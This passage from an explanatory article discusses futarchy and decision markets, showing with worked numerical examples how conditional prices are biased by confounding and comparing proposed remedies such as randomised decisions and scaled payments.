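| Weak | Not adopted | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The policy has a 50% chance of adoption, and the chance of both adoption and growth is 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31. A bet on growth given the policy is therefore worth 0.31/0.50 = $0.62, and a bet on growth without the policy is worth 0.19/0.50 = $0.38. Both prices are correct, although the policy has no effect on growth. If the government adopted the policy regardless of the economy, the chance of growth would be 50%.

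Traders who know that the policy is useless can't profit by pushing both prices to $0.50. If they sell the bet on growth given the policy at that price, they lose 12 cents on average whenever the policy is adopted.

Growth could be priced higher with a policy than without it even if the policy were harmful. If the policy cut the chance of growth by ten percentage points in both kinds of economy, growth given the policy would still be priced at $0.52, against $0.38 without it. The policy would have to cut the chance by more than 24 points for the first price to fall below the second.

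### Using conditional prices to choose

In 1999, Hanson proposed decision markets, which use conditional prices to advise on decisions. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of moving US troops. The market lists a security for each combination of war or no war and moving the troops or not. An adviser divides the prices to find the chance of war if the troops move and if they don't, then compares the two. Hanson later used the name futarchy for applying this idea to government. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that prices indicated would increase it.

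Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, also prefers securities on combinations to bets that an exchange may call off. Suppose a trader buys 100 bets on growth given the policy at $0.50 and sells them at $0.62. An exchange that may still cancel the bets must hold the $12 profit until the government decides. With securities on combinations, the same trades leave the trader with 12 securities that each pay $1 if the government adopts the policy, and the trader can sell them at once for about $0.50 each. This frees up money but doesn't change the conditional prices, so the bias remains.

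Statisticians call this bias confounding. The blogger Anders_H applied the idea to futarchy in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, and Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. In 2025, Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that futarchy "doesn't work". For example, people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. A trader betting on a stranger's death should take the stranger's vitamin D level into account even if the vitamin does nothing, because people with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier.

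Forecasts made outside markets can have the same problem. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes an AI model's forecast of what would follow a certain policy. The model's reasoning was mostly about how a world with that policy might come about, not about the policy's effects.

Real markets offer little evidence about how much harm the bias does. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique of Hanson's proposal, cites Ford, whose employees bet in the mid-2000s on whether proposed car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features with low prices did even worse than their prices implied. The paper suggests that traders thought any feature Ford bothered to test must have some merit. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the economists who studied these markets, learned that Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those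 bets. Traders who expected a refund had little reason to sell.

### Letting insiders trade, or prices decide

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the bias exists but thinks organisers can avoid it. It arises when a decision is based on information that arrives after prices are set. In the growth example, the government's choice reflects something about the economy that traders haven't seen.

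One remedy is to let officials trade. Suppose an official knows that the economy is strong and buys until a bet on growth costs $0.70 both with the policy and without it. The gap between the two prices disappears because traders can no longer learn anything about the economy from the government's choice. If the economy is weak, both prices fall to $0.30. This works only if officials trade on everything they know before the government consults the prices. Officials who have placed bets may also be tempted to choose whichever policy makes their winning bets count.

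The timing of information matters, as an experiment on Manifold, a play-money betting site, shows. Bailey set up a market that Dynomight had proposed. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser reveals which kind B is a day before the market closes, then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Before the announcement, a bet on B carries almost no risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A instead, and buyers of B will get their money back. Traders pushed B to 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, although A was more likely to land heads.

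Dynomight's coin example shows that early prices can be badly wrong. Once the organiser had revealed the coin, however, the prices were a sound guide, so Hanson advises using only prices from just before the decision. If nobody knows when that will be, the organiser can run a new market before each time the decision might be made, with "wait" as one of the options.

A second Manifold experiment used prices to choose the moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors, and the market won 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence either way.

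Hanson also suggests letting the prices make the decision, so that no official's private information can affect it. The critic of futarchy replies that traders' own beliefs can create the bias. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze statue of a bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce welfare. If traders believe that markets approve such projects only in good times, they will pay more for bets on welfare if the statue is approved than if it is rejected, and the market will approve it.

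The critic's formal model assumes that approval is more likely in good times, but doesn't derive this from how people trade. If the decision depends only on closing prices, approval can't reveal anything about the economy that isn't already in those prices. The price of the losing option can still be wrong, because the exchange cancels every bet on it. Suppose everyone knows that the economy is strong and that the statue would lower the chance of growth from 70% to 60%, but growth without the statue trades at $0.30. The statue is approved, and anyone who buys too little of the underpriced bet to change the decision just gets a refund.

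A large enough purchase would change the decision. In an LMSR with b = $100, raising the price from $0.30 to just over $0.60 costs about $56 and buys 125 securities. If the statue then loses, they are worth 70 cents each, or about $88. A mistaken belief can therefore survive only while nobody has the money and confidence to make such a purchase. A commenter on Dynomight's post similarly argued that the bias weakens when a trader's own purchase could cause the bet to stand.

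### Trading the common cause

Another remedy is for a combinatorial market to add a security on whether the economy is strong. The joint prices then give the chance of growth for each combination of economy and policy. In the growth example, growth is worth $0.70 in a strong economy and $0.30 in a weak one, with or without the policy. Weighting these prices by the 50% chance of each kind of economy gives 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = $0.50 with or without the policy, which is correct. Separate bets on growth given the policy and growth without it don't contain enough information for this calculation.

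The remedy requires somebody to identify the common cause and write a contract that settles on it. A contract on an imperfect substitute removes only part of the bias. Suppose the exchange can list only "unemployment is below 5%", which has a 90% chance of happening if the economy is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak. The same calculation then gives $0.56 with the policy and $0.44 without it, which leaves a gap of 12 cents, about half of the original 24. Any bias from a second common cause that nobody lists also remains.

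### Leaving some decisions to chance

A government could also decide some cases at random, as medical researchers do when they assign patients to treatments. Suppose it flips a coin 5% of the time and otherwise decides as before. If bets count whether or not the decision was random, this barely helps. The price of growth given the policy falls from $0.62 to $0.614, and the price of growth without it rises from $0.38 to $0.386. The critic of futarchy derives the general rule that randomising 5% of decisions removes only 5% of the bias.

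The exchange has to cancel the bets unless a coin flip makes the decision. Strong and weak economies are then equally likely whichever way the coin lands, so both prices are $0.50. But a bet on growth given the policy stands only 2.5% of the time, so a trader who spots a ten-cent error expects to make only a quarter of a cent from correcting it. An organiser with twenty similar decisions could announce that a coin flip will settle exactly one of them. Traders could then use the same money to bet on all twenty, because only one set of bets could stand.

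The critic also worries about manipulation. Suppose a coin settles 1% of decisions, and officials choose the option with the higher price in 80% of the others. A company hoping for a $1 million contract could afford to risk about $158 million on pushing up its own price, because it would lose the money only 0.5% of the time. Other traders could profit from opposing it, but just as rarely. The critic also claims that any price officials act on must become biased again, but that doesn't follow when bets stand only after a coin flip, because officials' other decisions don't affect what the bets pay.

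In the Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests the cheaper method of rejecting at random about 5% of the changes the government would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but with ordinary conditional bets it raises the price of growth without the policy only from $0.38 to $0.39 in the example. The bets should instead be conditional on the random rejection itself, a possibility one reader raised. The economy is strong in 80% of the cases in which the government would accept the policy, whether or not it then rejects it at random. A bet on growth is therefore worth $0.62 after either a random rejection or adoption, which correctly shows that the policy has no effect.

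### When traders can choose which bets count

Letting prices decide can also leave traders unrewarded for correcting those prices, even without a hidden cause. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Market prices give A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is actually 70% and that B's price is right. If the expert corrects A's price, the manager still hires B and the exchange calls off the bets on A, so the expert earns nothing.

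The expert can instead push B's price down to 65%, so that the manager hires A. This voids the false bets on B but not the bets on A. With an LMSR and b = $100, the expert earns $2.16 on average, and the manager gets a developer who is ten percentage points less likely than B to finish on time.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty every trader's best choice when the decision-maker takes the option with the best final forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision method that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an option that nobody will choose receive the same payments for the same reports, so the payments can't make both prefer to be honest. Dynomight's post has a similar theorem about markets that refund every bet if the final price is too low. Whatever the payment formula, a trader's beliefs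 about the refunded cases can't affect what the trader is willing to pay.

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance and divide each payment by the chance of the option chosen. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with a 90% chance and the other developer with a 10% chance. Payments on the favourite are then divided by 0.9, and payments on the other developer are multiplied by ten. The expert's average earnings in the two cases are:

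| Expert's report | Manager always hires the favourite | Manager uses 90% and 10%, with scaled payments |
|---|---|---|
| A at 70%, B at 80% (honest) | $0.00 | $2.16 |
| A at 70%, B at 65% | $2.16 | −$3.26 |

With scaled payments, the lie about B costs the expert $5.42 on average, whoever the manager is more likely to hire.

The scaling can also remove the bias from the growth example, if the government discloses the chance of adoption it used. Bets on growth given the policy would pay 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much in a strong economy and 1/0.2 = 5 times as much in a weak one. Adoption is four times as common in a strong economy, but each bet there pays a quarter as much, so the two economies have equal weight and the price is $0.50. A government that decides by judgment rather than by lottery would have difficulty stating that chance.

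Chen and colleagues proved that the organiser's maximum loss grows as the lottery becomes more lopsided. If B's market opens at 50% with b = $100, the organiser can lose up to $69 with ordinary payments. That maximum rises to $693 if B has a 10% chance of being hired, and to $6,931 if B has a 1% chance. Their method also required contracts with variable payouts or large deposits. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed a version in which people trade securities and earn the same amount on average, although the payment in any one case can differ. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making real decisions with such markets as a hard problem.

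The manager also has to honour the lottery, which sometimes means hiring the other developer after traders have identified the better one. Chen and colleagues doubted that anyone would believe a manager who promised to do this.
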